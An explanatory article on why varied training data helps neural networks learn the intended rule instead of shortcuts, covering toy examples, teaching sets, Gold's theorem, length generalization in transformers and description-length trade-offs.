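# When diverse training data makes a neural network learn the intended rule

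## Many rules fit the same training data

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", by passing numbers through layers of small connected units. It learns its rule from examples that engineers collect with the right answers attached. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's answers match those answers. But a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule, so the network may learn one its designers didn't want. A common remedy is to vary the training data so that unwanted rules give wrong answers during training, when the procedure can still correct them. Whether this works depends a lot on what varies, and researchers use the word "diversity" for several different things.

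### How training works

Training starts from random connection strengths, or weights. The network receives an example and produces an answer, and a formula called the loss function measures how far that answer is from the correct one, the label. An optimiser then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, works from a small random batch of examples at a time. The process repeats with more examples for as many rounds as the developers' budget allows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of large systems first pretrain a model on massive amounts of diverse data to give it a broad base, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets chosen for a purpose.

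The designers' intentions affect this loop only through the examples and their labels. The intended rule is the input-to-output rule, or the goal, that the designers want the network to follow on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A consistent rule is any rule that gives the right answer on all the training data. If the labels are correct, the intended rule is consistent, but so are other rules, and a loss function that scores only the answers cannot distinguish between them.

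Some of the rules that fit the training data are shortcuts, which do well on that data but fail where a correlation present in training no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classed failures in image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software as shortcut learning. In one case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. When a network learns to act for reward, a shortcut can be a proxy goal, which earned reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

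When several rules fit the training data, ordinary testing doesn't show which one a network has learned. Developers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside as a test set, so the test inputs are in-distribution, meaning they arise in the same way as the training data and carry the same correlations. Out-of-distribution inputs arise in a different way, like scans from a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A plain three-layer network sorted new pictures of this kind easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to use location. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, and so would recognising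 shape. No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules, however large it is. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) observe in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that even with unlimited training data, a network can score perfectly in-distribution while recognising birds by the blue sky behind them.

### An example with colour, shape and size

Suppose someone wants a network to answer "yes" to pictures of toy cubes and "no" to pictures of toy balls. The toys can be red, blue or green, and large or small, but in the training set every cube happens to be large and red and every ball small and blue. A rule's description length is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write it in a given language, in this case a language of instructions about pixels. Here are four rules that fit this training set, each with an invented description length.

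- Colour, 10 bits: look at one pixel of the object and answer yes if it is red.
- Size, 30 bits: count the object's pixels and answer yes if there are many.
- Shape, 100 bits: follow the outline and answer yes if it has corners.
- Shape with an exception, 110 bits: do the same, but answer no if the object is green.

The intended rule uses shape. The rules that use colour and size are shortcuts, and both are shorter than the intended rule. Nobody would propose the rule about green objects, but the training set has no green objects, so no training example contradicts it.

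Adding a thousand more pictures of large red cubes and small blue balls would not rule out any of the four rules, because each rule answers all of them correctly. Ruling out a rival rule requires a distinguishing example, meaning a training example on which that rule and the intended rule give different answers. For example, a single large blue cube labeled "yes" rules out any rule that requires the object to be red.

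| Training item and its label | Colour | Size | Shape | Shape, except green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube: yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small blue ball: no | no | no | no | no |
| Added: large blue cube: yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes | yes |
| Added: large blue ball: no | no | yes (wrong) | no | no |
| Added: large green cube: yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes | no (wrong) |

The blue cube removes the colour rule, but the size rule still fits and is the shortest of the three that remain, so a learner that favours short rules would switch from the colour shortcut to the size shortcut. The large blue ball removes the size rule. It also has the same colour and size as the blue cube but the opposite label, so no rule built from colour and size alone, not even a patched-up one such as "red or large", can get both right. The green cube then removes the exception.

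Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this one in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (DNNs are deep neural networks). They trained three types of network on pictures of simple geometric objects in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. All three types followed colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour counted as the right answer. Two of them scored at chance when any other cue counted as the right answer. When colour no longer predicted the label in training, the networks followed scale instead.

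Even a small set of possible inputs allows many consistent rules. Three colours, two sizes and two shapes make 12 kinds of toy. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. The original training set gives the answer for two kinds, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules that fit it perfectly. Each new kind of toy halves that number, so 128 rules still fit after all three additions. Only a training set with all 12 kinds leaves just one rule, and nobody can collect a similarly complete set of photographs.

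A vote among the consistent rules can't identify the intended one either, because for any kind of toy missing from the training set, exactly half of them answer yes and half answer no. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s, by which every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that learning works anyway because real data is far more regular than a random labelling, and neural networks also favour regularity. This tendency is usually called simplicity bias. Among the consistent rules, trained networks tend to end up with ones that are simple by a measure that depends on the network. In the toy example, this bias helps the designers by favouring shape over shape-with-an-exception, but it also favours colour over shape.

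### Kinds of training diversity

Training diversity is variation in the training data, but the term is too vague to be of much use until someone specifies what varies. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) note that diversity usually increases with dataset size but can also increase while the size stays the same. They measure diversity by counting the different ways of building a phrase, so "a cat" and "the mice" count as one construction and "a cat on a mat" counts as another.

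The simplest kind of diversity is more examples, but as the thousand extra toys show, these don't help if they fit all the same rules. In practice, more examples can help because few real correlations are perfect. Cows sometimes stand on beaches, and a larger dataset will contain more pictures of them there. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict ranges of dataset size in which more data rules out trivial shortcuts. But Geirhos and colleagues report that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

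*RynnValue* (2026) separated the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data by comparing datasets with similar total numbers of recordings. Its model estimates how far a robot is from finishing its current task. Adding tasks kept lowering the model's error on unseen tasks across the whole range, whereas adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping.

Adding sources means collecting data from more people, places or instruments. For *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of human demonstrations for training robots, researchers held the amount of data fixed and varied the number of demonstrators and scenes, up to 16 of each. The tasks were folding clothes and putting a cup on a saucer. Using more demonstrators or more scenes improved predictions, and using more scenes did so more reliably. A new source can help because an accidental correlation in one place may be absent in another.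 But if every toy factory paints its cubes red, photographs from ten factories are no better than photographs from one. Both robotics projects measured error in new situations, so their results show that the models learned something better, but not which rule they learned.

Varied irrelevant features are differences that the intended rule ignores, such as colour when the task is to identify shape. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test. A network was trained to fill in missing properties of objects in a picture, but certain combinations of colour and shape were left out of the training set. With eight colours, the network named shapes well in familiar combinations but did far worse than chance in the missing ones. Adding more data with eight colours slightly lowered accuracy on the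 missing combinations. Using 216 colours instead raised it by up to 89 percentage points, and training on a quarter of the data with 216 colours gave much better results than training on the full dataset with eight.

The hypothesis behind that experiment was that many colours make the combinations harder to memorise. This mechanism differs from contradiction, because irrelevant variation can make a shortcut rule longer without providing a counterexample to it. Suppose the toy cubes came in a hundred arbitrary shades and the balls in another hundred. Colour would still predict every label, but the colour rule would be a long list of shades, while the shape rule would stay the same length.

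The most direct way to diversify training data is to add examples that distinguish the intended rule from others that fit. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call data in which cues such as colour and shape always agree a "diagonal dataset". They argue that no method can determine from such data alone which cue the designers want. Adding a small share of examples in which the cues disagree, even 1% or less, can make the problem solvable.

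### What the strategy takes for granted

The strategy is to vary the training data until every rule simpler than the intended one fails on at least one example. A learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the data would then learn the intended one. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) lists changing the data as one prominent direction in work against shortcuts, alongside changing the training procedure.

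Someone has to produce the distinguishing examples and label them correctly. With toys, this only requires painting some of them blue. In other tasks, the designers must first work out which shortcuts to contradict, and some of those that Geirhos and colleagues describe are fine-grained image patterns that people can barely see. A wrong guess can do harm. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a cat detector trained on pictures in which cats, dogs and people often appear together. Giving extra weight to pictures of a cat with a dog but no person helps if the network has been relying on the people, but makes the problem worse if it has been relying on the dogs. Teney and colleagues add that harder tasks have more patterns that are simpler than the real solution, so distinguishing examples are probably needed most where they are hardest to produce. A careless labeller can also do harm by going by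 colour and marking the blue cube "no", because that picture then contradicts the intended rule.

Simplicity also depends on the network. In English, "red", "large" and "cube" are about equally short, and the toy example ranked the rules as it did only because it described them in a language about pixels. The network that del Río and colleagues used cuts each picture into patches, and they suggest that it can identify colour from one patch but needs several to identify a shape. The ranking differs for other network designs. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have learned the location shortcut in the example with the stars and moons. Designers who rely on their own sense of what is simple may therefore put their effort into ruling out rules the network was unlikely to learn.

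Finally, training has to find the simplest rule that fits. Simplicity bias is well documented, but it doesn't guarantee this. Teney and colleagues point out that the bias comes from the training procedure as well as the network, since people can construct networks by hand that generalise arbitrarily badly. The training settings also matter. According to Geirhos and colleagues, large weight adjustments favour simple patterns shared across many examples, while small ones make memorisation easier.

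In the toy example, even a learner that always finds the shortest rule can keep the colour rule by memorising exceptions. If one photograph of a large blue cube contradicts the rule, the learner can change it to "colour, except in this one photograph". If each exception adds 20 bits, the 10-bit colour rule grows to 30 bits, still far shorter than the 100-bit shape rule. Four different photographs of blue cubes bring it to 90 bits, and a fifth brings it to 110, which is longer than the intended shape rule.

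## Proofs about learners that choose the simplest consistent rule

Researchers can prove how many examples the strategy needs if they replace the neural network with an ideal learner, which considers every rule in some class and outputs the simplest one that fits the training data. No practical training procedure works like this. The ideal case is still useful because it shows which rival rules designers must contradict with training data and which they can ignore, and because some of the limits proved for it hold for every other learner.

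### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) gives a class of 13 rules over five inputs. One rule labels every input "no". For each input, another rule labels only that input "yes", so a teaching set for the all-no rule must contain all five inputs. The rule that labels only the fifth input "yes" needs just one example, because no other rule labels that input "yes". For the toys, where any labelling counted as a rule, a teaching set needs all 12 kinds.

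A learner that picks the simplest consistent rule can learn the intended rule from less data. If the intended rule is the all-no rule, and that is the simplest in its class, this learner outputs it before seeing any examples, and no correct label contradicts it. In general, the training set has to contradict only the rivals that are at least as simple as the intended rule. Any number of more complicated rivals can fit the data, since the learner never selects them.

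With the toys, this means that one extra picture is enough. A small blue cube labelled "yes" differs from the original small blue ball only in shape, so it contradicts the colour rule, the size rule and any mixture of the two. The training data doesn't need a green cube, because the rule with an exception for green objects is longer than the plain shape rule. If the learner can memorise single photographs as exceptions, it needs five different pictures of small blue cubes instead of one.

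The same effect can make an impossible teaching problem possible. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, list six rules from an infinite class. No finite set of examples singles out any of the six. They give each rule a weight, and the learner outputs the heaviest rule that fits the examples. One rule with a weight of 0.05 has three heavier rivals. One example contradicts two of them and another contradicts the third, so two examples are enough to teach the rule, although other rules still fit both.

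### How many examples a teacher needs

The number of examples needed depends on the class of rules and on how the learner ranks them. Hernández-Orallo and Telle studied rules written in a universal programming language, which can express any computation, and ranked them by the length of their shortest program. They assumed that the rules people want to teach also tend to be short, with each extra bit halving a rule's probability. Their upper bound on the average size of a teaching set is 1 + √2 examples, or about 2.4. (Their sum seems to count only half the programs of each length, and correcting this doubles the bound to about 4.8.) The average is low because it mostly reflects very short programs, and any particular long program could need many more examples.

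To find a teaching set, the teacher, who chooses the examples, must determine which shorter programs compute a different rule and which compute the same rule in another form. No algorithm can decide this for all programs. Hernández-Orallo and Telle added running time to the measure of complexity, which made the learner computable but left the teacher uncomputable.

In 2019 Ferri, Telle and Hernández-Orallo proposed measuring teaching size, the number of bits in the examples, instead of counting the examples. A teaching set can then be compared directly with the program it identifies, and in their experiments on a simple universal language the teaching set was usually smaller than the program. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found that example sets of at most six bits were enough for a simplest-rule learner to identify 2,032 programs.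 The paper also tested all 256 yes-or-no rules on three binary inputs. Sets of up to five examples identified 219 of them, and the other 37 needed more than five of the eight possible inputs.

Some results assume a more cooperative learner, which also rejects any rule the teacher would have taught with a smaller set. With such a learner, a rule needs a large teaching set only if all the smaller sets that fit it are already assigned to other rules. *When Redundancy Matters* used this to argue that large teaching sets occur only in large classes of rules, and *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) studies the counting problem behind the argument. Ordinary network training does not involve this kind of reasoning about a teacher.

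Mansouri and Zilles quote a more general result that, for any finite class, some order of preference lets a learner identify any rule from at most about 39.4*d*² examples, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In that theorem the mathematician picks the order to make teaching easy, but people training a network have to work with whatever order its simplicity bias produces.

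### Random examples

People don't choose most training examples one by one, but a counting argument gives a guarantee for examples drawn at random. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules have descriptions of up to 100 bits. A rule that errs on at least 1% of inputs has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of fitting *n* random examples. Multiplying these two bounds shows that with about 7,500 examples, the chance that any rule this short and this inaccurate still fits is less than 1%.

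*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) applies this kind of argument to networks. Its measure of description length is low for networks whose weights repeat in regular patterns. If a short program generates the labels, then among the networks that fit *n* examples, the one with the shortest description has an error rate of at most roughly the program's complexity divided by *n*. For example, when the task is to recognize prime numbers up to *N*, the bound on the error rate is proportional to ln *N* / *n*. Only about one number in ln *N* is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error rate of only about 1 / ln *N*. The bound guarantees a clearly lower error rate than that only when *n* is well above (ln *N*)², which is about 190 for numbers up to a million.

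The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training pictures, so it does not rule out the colour shortcut if every cube in that distribution is red.

A proof from November 2026 has the same limitation. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show that a small part of any training set, plus a few extra bits, is enough to reconstruct a rule that fits the whole set. However large the set is, about *d*² examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rules are rectangles, for instance, four points are enough, one for each side. An AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. (Mansouri and Zilles claimed a quadratic bound in the title of a paper four years earlier, but Cai and colleagues describe even a polynomial bound as open until theirs.) The kept examples all come from the original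 training set, so compression can't add a blue cube if that set has none.

### Gold's theorem and length complexity

The learner labels every input correctly only if each simpler rival to the intended rule mislabels at least one training example. Theorists often study this with rules that answer yes or no to strings of 0s and 1s of any length. The training set contains every string up to some length *N*, with its correct label.

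In 1967 E. M. Gold proved that some finite *N* is enough for a very wide range of classes. His learner goes down a list of all the rules in the class and outputs the first one that fits the data. Only finitely many rules come before the intended one, and each of those is wrong on at least one string. Once *N* is large enough that the data include such a string for each earlier rule, the learner outputs the intended rule and never changes its answer.

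Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call this learner the minimum-complexity interpolator when the list runs from simple rules to complex ones. (An interpolator fits every training example.) They point out that Gold's theorem gives no idea how large *N* has to be. If the answer is a billion, the theorem is true but nobody will ever see the learner succeed. So they define the length complexity of a class, which is the smallest length at which any two different rules come apart. If *F_c* is the set of rules with complexity at most *c*, then

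N(*F_c*) is the smallest *n* such that any two different rules in *F_c* give different answers to at least one string of length *n* or less.

The minimum-complexity interpolator needs training strings of exactly this length, and no learner can identify every rule of complexity at most *c* from shorter ones. If training stops short of this length, two such rules agree on every training string but differ on some longer one. The training set is the same whichever of the two is intended, so any learner gives the same output in both cases and is wrong in one of them. If training reaches this length, every rival that is no more complex than the intended rule is ruled out by some training example, so the interpolator outputs the intended rule. This optimality holds for the worst case. A learner with a different bias might identify one particular rule from shorter strings, but it would then fail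 to identify some other rule that is no more complex.

Chen and colleagues worked out the lengths for several classes:

| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | number of states, *c* | 2*c* − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | description length, *c* | no computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP programs | largest constant, *T* | O(*T*²) |
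| Two-layer C-RASP programs, restricted | largest constant, *T*, and number of heads, *K* | O(*T*^O(*K*)) |

The notation O(*T*²) means at most some constant times *T*², once *T* is large.

### A two-state example

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and answers based on the state it ends in. The rule "yes if the number of 1s is even" needs two states, one for even and one for odd. Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing. The formula gives a training length of 2 × 2 − 2 = 2.

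There are only three strings up to length 1: the empty string (yes), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). They settle what the automaton does in its starting state, but none of them continues after a 1. In the other state, a 0 could lead to either state and so could a 1, which leaves four two-state automata that fit. The strings of length 2 distinguish them:

| Answer yes if | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
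| the number of 1s is even (intended) | yes | no | no | yes |
| there are no 1s | yes | no | no | no (wrong) |
| the string does not end in 1 | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| the run of 1s at the end has even length, counting zero as even | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes |

Only the intended rule is left. The strings 00 and 01 eliminated no rules, because all four give the correct answer on them. Leaving out either 10 or 11 would have left a rival rule that also fit the data.

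More complicated rules can also fit the data. The rule "yes unless there is exactly one 1" fits all seven strings up to length 2 and first goes wrong on 111. It needs three states, so the learner never picks it while a two-state rule fits. But if it had been the intended rule, the learner would still have picked the two-state rule, and designers would have needed longer strings to correct the error.

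Hernández-Orallo and Telle prove the general bound. They take two automata with *c* states each and sort the 2*c* states into two groups, those that answer yes and those that answer no. They then keep splitting any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol. Each round adds at least one group, so the splitting ends after at most 2*c* − 2 rounds, and each round corresponds to one more symbol in the string that distinguishes the automata. They also construct pairs of automata that agree on every string shorter than this bound, so it can't be improved. For ten states the bound is 18 symbols, and there are 524,287 strings of that length or less.

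### Grammars and models of transformers

Context-free grammars can describe nested structures, such as correctly matched brackets, to any depth. Gold's theorem covers them, so a finite training length is always enough, but no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If one could, it could also be used to check whether two grammars describe the same strings, by calculating the length and comparing the grammars on every string up to it. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can do this for all pairs of grammars. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a class has a computable training length exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions express the same rule. The lack of such an algorithm also prevents a teacher from computing teaching sets for arbitrary programs.

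C-RASP is a small programming language that models transformers, the network design behind most large language models. Its programs count symbols and compare the counts. A one-layer program in the table outputs yes when *a* × (number of 1s) − *b* × (length) − *d* is greater than zero, where *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers between −*T* and *T*, and *a* is positive. Rules in this class can be hard to tell apart with short strings. For example, "more than 8/9 of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 9/10 of the symbols are 1s" agree on every string shorter than ten symbols and first differ on a string with nine 1s and one 0.

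A two-layer program has *K* heads, each of which checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far is above some threshold. The second layer takes a weighted count of how often each head found the share above its threshold. The training length that Chen and colleagues prove sufficient grows exponentially with *K*. They have no matching lower bound, but they suspect some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

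Their two-layer programs leave out constant terms, so they can't express a condition such as "at most four more *a*s than *b*s". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that without such restrictions, the training length needed for two-layer C-RASP grows faster than any computable function of program size. For any polynomial equation, they construct a program that answers yes to at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions, so none can decide whether one of these programs ever differs from the program that always answers no. A computable bound on the training length would make this decidable.

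Real transformers have limited numerical precision, and accounting for this restores a bound on the training length needed. Yang and colleagues show that a transformer that rounds its numbers at every step, including in attention, where it combines information from different positions, corresponds to a C-RASP program that can count only up to a threshold. For these programs, a training length exponential in program size is always enough and sometimes necessary. For example, suppose the only symbol is *a*. The number in the rule "yes if there are exactly 1,000,000 *a*s" takes about 20 bits to write, but the rule differs from "always no" only on the string of a million *a*s.

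Training on every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of examples, which is impractical. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this number to a single exponential for threshold-counting programs and for one-layer C-RASP. They prove that two different programs always disagree on some string that is short once repeated blocks are replaced with one copy and a count. A designer who wants variety in length may therefore do better with a few long, repetitive strings than with many more shorter ones.

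Experiments have repeatedly found that transformers trained on short strings cannot tell whether longer strings contain an even number of some symbol. This is the two-state rule from the example above, so a rule that is about as simple as possible for an automaton is evidently not simple for a transformer. If the rule also requires at most *k* copies of the symbol, C-RASP can express it for any *k*, and by a well-known conjecture about C-RASP and its relatives, transformers should extend it to longer strings, but they fail even at *k* = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues use their result to explain this failure. The number of training examples they prove sufficient is exponential in *k* for the rule with this limit, but only polynomial in *k* for "more than *k* copies", which transformers learned much better in their experiments. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure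 but don't prove what causes it.

### Inputs that training cannot include

The argument that no learner can succeed with only shorter strings also applies to photographs and any other kind of input. If two rules agree on every input that could appear in training, the training set is the same whichever rule the designers want, so adding more examples, tasks or sources makes no difference. The missing inputs may be impractical to include, like strings of a million symbols, or may not exist yet. Suppose a toy factory will start making glass toys next year. The rules "yes to cubes" and "yes to cubes unless they are glass" agree on every photograph that anyone can take today. A simplest-rule learner will choose the first rule because the exception takes extra bits to describe. This is the right choice if the designers want glass cubes to count, but if they don't, no photograph available today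 will correct the learner.

Real training also differs from this learner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum-complexity interpolator is computationally intractable in general, and that even finding the smallest automaton for a language is NP-hard. They study it to avoid analysing gradient-based training, which is very difficult even for two-layer networks. This affects their positive and negative results differently. If the training data leaves two rules tied, it does so for a neural network as much as for an ideal learner. But a training set that would lead the ideal learner to the intended rule may lead a network to a different one, because the network ranks rules differently or training never finds the simplest rule.

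Experiments with transformers suggest that this matters in practice. Yang and colleagues report that some transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of 150, and some trained on up to 40 handled 500, but accuracy always fell when the strings were long enough. The networks were large enough to express the correct rule, and results often depended on the starting weights and the learning rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have failed partly because the training strings would have had to be impractically long.

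Networks also differ from the minimum-complexity interpolator in how they handle mislabelled examples. The interpolator has to fit every label, so a single mistake permanently rules out the intended rule. A network doesn't have to fit every label, so it can keep the shape rule despite one mislabelled blue cube, but it can also keep the colour rule despite a correctly labelled one.

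## The trade-off between a rule's complexity and its errors

Marty and colleagues model the network as a learner that chooses the rule with the lowest combined penalty for length and errors. They use this model to predict when a network will keep using a shortcut despite a few training examples that distinguish it from the intended rule. Network training has no explicit step that compares rules this way, so experiments must test whether networks behave as the model predicts.

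### Measuring both costs in bits

The idea comes from data compression. Suppose two people have the same training pictures, but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule, followed by corrections to its predictions. A longer rule is worth sending only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in length. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, used this approach to choose between decision trees, which classify an object through a series of simple tests.

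In the version that Marty and colleagues use, a rule assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gave the correct label a probability of *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The expected cost of a rule on *N* examples, leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, is

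total cost = *L* + *N* × *e*

where *L* is the rule's description length and *e* is its excess error, the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictor would need.

Two rules cost the same when *L*₁ + *N* × *e*₁ = *L*₂ + *N* × *e*₂. Solving for *N* gives the size of dataset at which the learner switches from the shorter rule to the longer one:

*N* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

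This only works if the longer rule has the smaller error. Otherwise the shorter rule is cheaper at every size.

### A lower and an upper limit on the data

Suppose the toy photographs now come from many factories, most of which paint their cubes red. The shortcut uses colour. It takes 20 bits to describe and has an excess error of 0.15 bits per example, because a few factories use other colours. The intended rule uses shape. It takes 220 bits and has an excess error of 0.05, because the corners are hard to see in some photographs. A third rule recognises the factory from the background and then applies that factory's own colour code. This source-specific rule takes 5,220 bits and has no excess error. (All these numbers are invented.)

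| Training examples | Cost of shortcut | Cost of intended rule | Cost of source-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **170** | 270 | 5,220 |
| 2,000 | **320** | **320** | 5,220 |
| 10,000 | 1,520 | **720** | 5,220 |
| 100,000 | 15,020 | **5,220** | **5,220** |
| 1,000,000 | 150,020 | 50,220 | **5,220** |

The shortcut has the lowest total for complexity and errors up to 200 / 0.10 = 2,000 examples. The intended rule has the lowest total from there to 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000 examples, and the source-specific rule has the lowest beyond that.

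More diverse sources can lower the first limit without adding data. If the designers replace some photographs with ones from factories that use other colours, the shortcut's excess error might rise to 0.55 bits, and the first limit would fall to 200 / 0.50 = 400 examples. If a rule's stated confidence matches its accuracy and the labels are fully predictable, 0.15 bits corresponds to mistakes on about 2% of examples and 0.55 bits to about 13%. The shortcut can therefore become uncompetitive without failing very often.

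Above the upper limit, more data leads the network to learn a different rule, because the intended rule's small errors add up. Over 100,000 photographs, encoding those errors takes 5,000 bits, which is enough to describe every factory and its colour code. A rule that relies on those descriptions is excellent on the training factories but useless at a new one, like the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. There would be no upper limit if the intended rule predicted the training labels as well as any rule could, because recognising a photograph's source would not reduce errors.

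Suppose the extra 5,000 bits cover 100 factories at 50 bits each. Describing a factory is worthwhile once it contributes more than 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 photographs. Doubling the number of factories doesn't change this comparison if each contributes as many photographs as before, but if the total number of photographs stays the same, each factory contributes half as many and may fall below the threshold.

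Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes keep a network using the intended rule. They also conclude that pretraining on diverse data can reduce the number of bits needed to describe complex rules, because the network already contains part of the description. If a pretrained network could already detect corners, and the shape rule therefore took only 60 more bits to describe, the lower limit would be 400 examples instead of 2,000. But pretraining could also make factories easier to recognise, which would reduce the upper limit.

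### The coloured-digit experiment

To test the formula, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as "less than 5" or "5 or more". Each picture contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark made of 32 on-or-off pixels along the right-hand edge. The pictures came from two simulated sources. Red went with the label "5 or more" in one source and "less than 5" in the other.

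In the first setup, three quarters of the pictures came from one source and there were no watermarks. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. The formula predicts that a network will use colour when it has little data and shape when it has more.

The researchers designed the second setup to produce an upper limit. The two sources were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Before colouring the digits, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Each source had its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the source, apply its colour code and get every label right, including the flipped ones.

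Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length from learning curves, because nobody can read it directly from a network's weights. They isolated one clue by shuffling the others, trained new networks on larger and larger datasets, and measured how well each network predicted the next batch of labels. The description length is the total loss above the final level, added up over the training examples. For example, if the loss stays 0.5 bits above its final level for the first 400 examples and then drops to it, the description length is 200 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

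They then trained networks on the complete pictures and shuffled one clue at a time in the test set. If shuffling the colours lowers accuracy more than shuffling the shapes, the network relies more on colour. Across settings, the dataset size at which networks switched clues was close to the predicted size, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to watermarks later when there were more watermarks. In the second setup, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined, as the formula predicts.

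This is good evidence for the trade-off, but it comes from a very simple setting. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating description lengths requires so much retraining. The calculation also considers only rules that use separate clues, so it predicts a sudden switch. The real networks changed gradually and probably combined clues along the way.

A bigger limitation is that the description lengths came from the same kind of network whose behaviour they were meant to predict. In the experiment, the speed at which a network learned each clue on its own predicted which one it would use when the clues competed. This doesn't show that designers could make the same prediction by looking at the rules themselves. Designers would also need to know the competing rules in advance.

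### Shortcuts with a list of exceptions

A network with enough capacity can also keep a shortcut by memorising the exceptions to it. The toy example put the cost at 20 bits per exception. Quinlan and Rivest give a more general formula for the cost of listing *k* exceptions among *n* examples:

log₂(*b* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *k*)

The first term covers the number of exceptions, where *b* is the largest number allowed (about half of *n* for yes-or-no labels). The second term covers which examples are exceptions, since C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples from *n*.

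The 20-bit shortcut needs a list of its exceptions, while a 220-bit intended rule makes no errors. With 1,000 training examples, listing 20 exceptions takes about 147 bits, so the shortcut and its list total 167 bits and are shorter than the intended rule. With 40 exceptions the total is about 267 bits, and the intended rule is shorter. The two are equal at about 30 exceptions, or 3% of the dataset. In a dataset of a million examples, each exception takes more bits to identify, so they are equal at about ten exceptions, or 0.001%. The number of exceptions therefore matters much more than their share of the dataset.

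The intended rule is at a greater disadvantage when it also makes errors, because it then needs its own list of exceptions. If it is wrong on 5% of the training examples and the shortcut is wrong on only 1%, the shortcut is the shorter rule and has the shorter list. Adding more data with the same mix of examples will not change that.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this pattern in simulations. Their 3,000 examples had a noisy intended feature and a much clearer shortcut feature, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. Even though training gave extra weight to the rare combinations of label and shortcut, large models that fit every training example had an error of about 55% on the combination where they did worst. The best small model, which couldn't memorise every example, had an error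 of 28.5% on its worst combination. When the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, the large models did better than the small ones.

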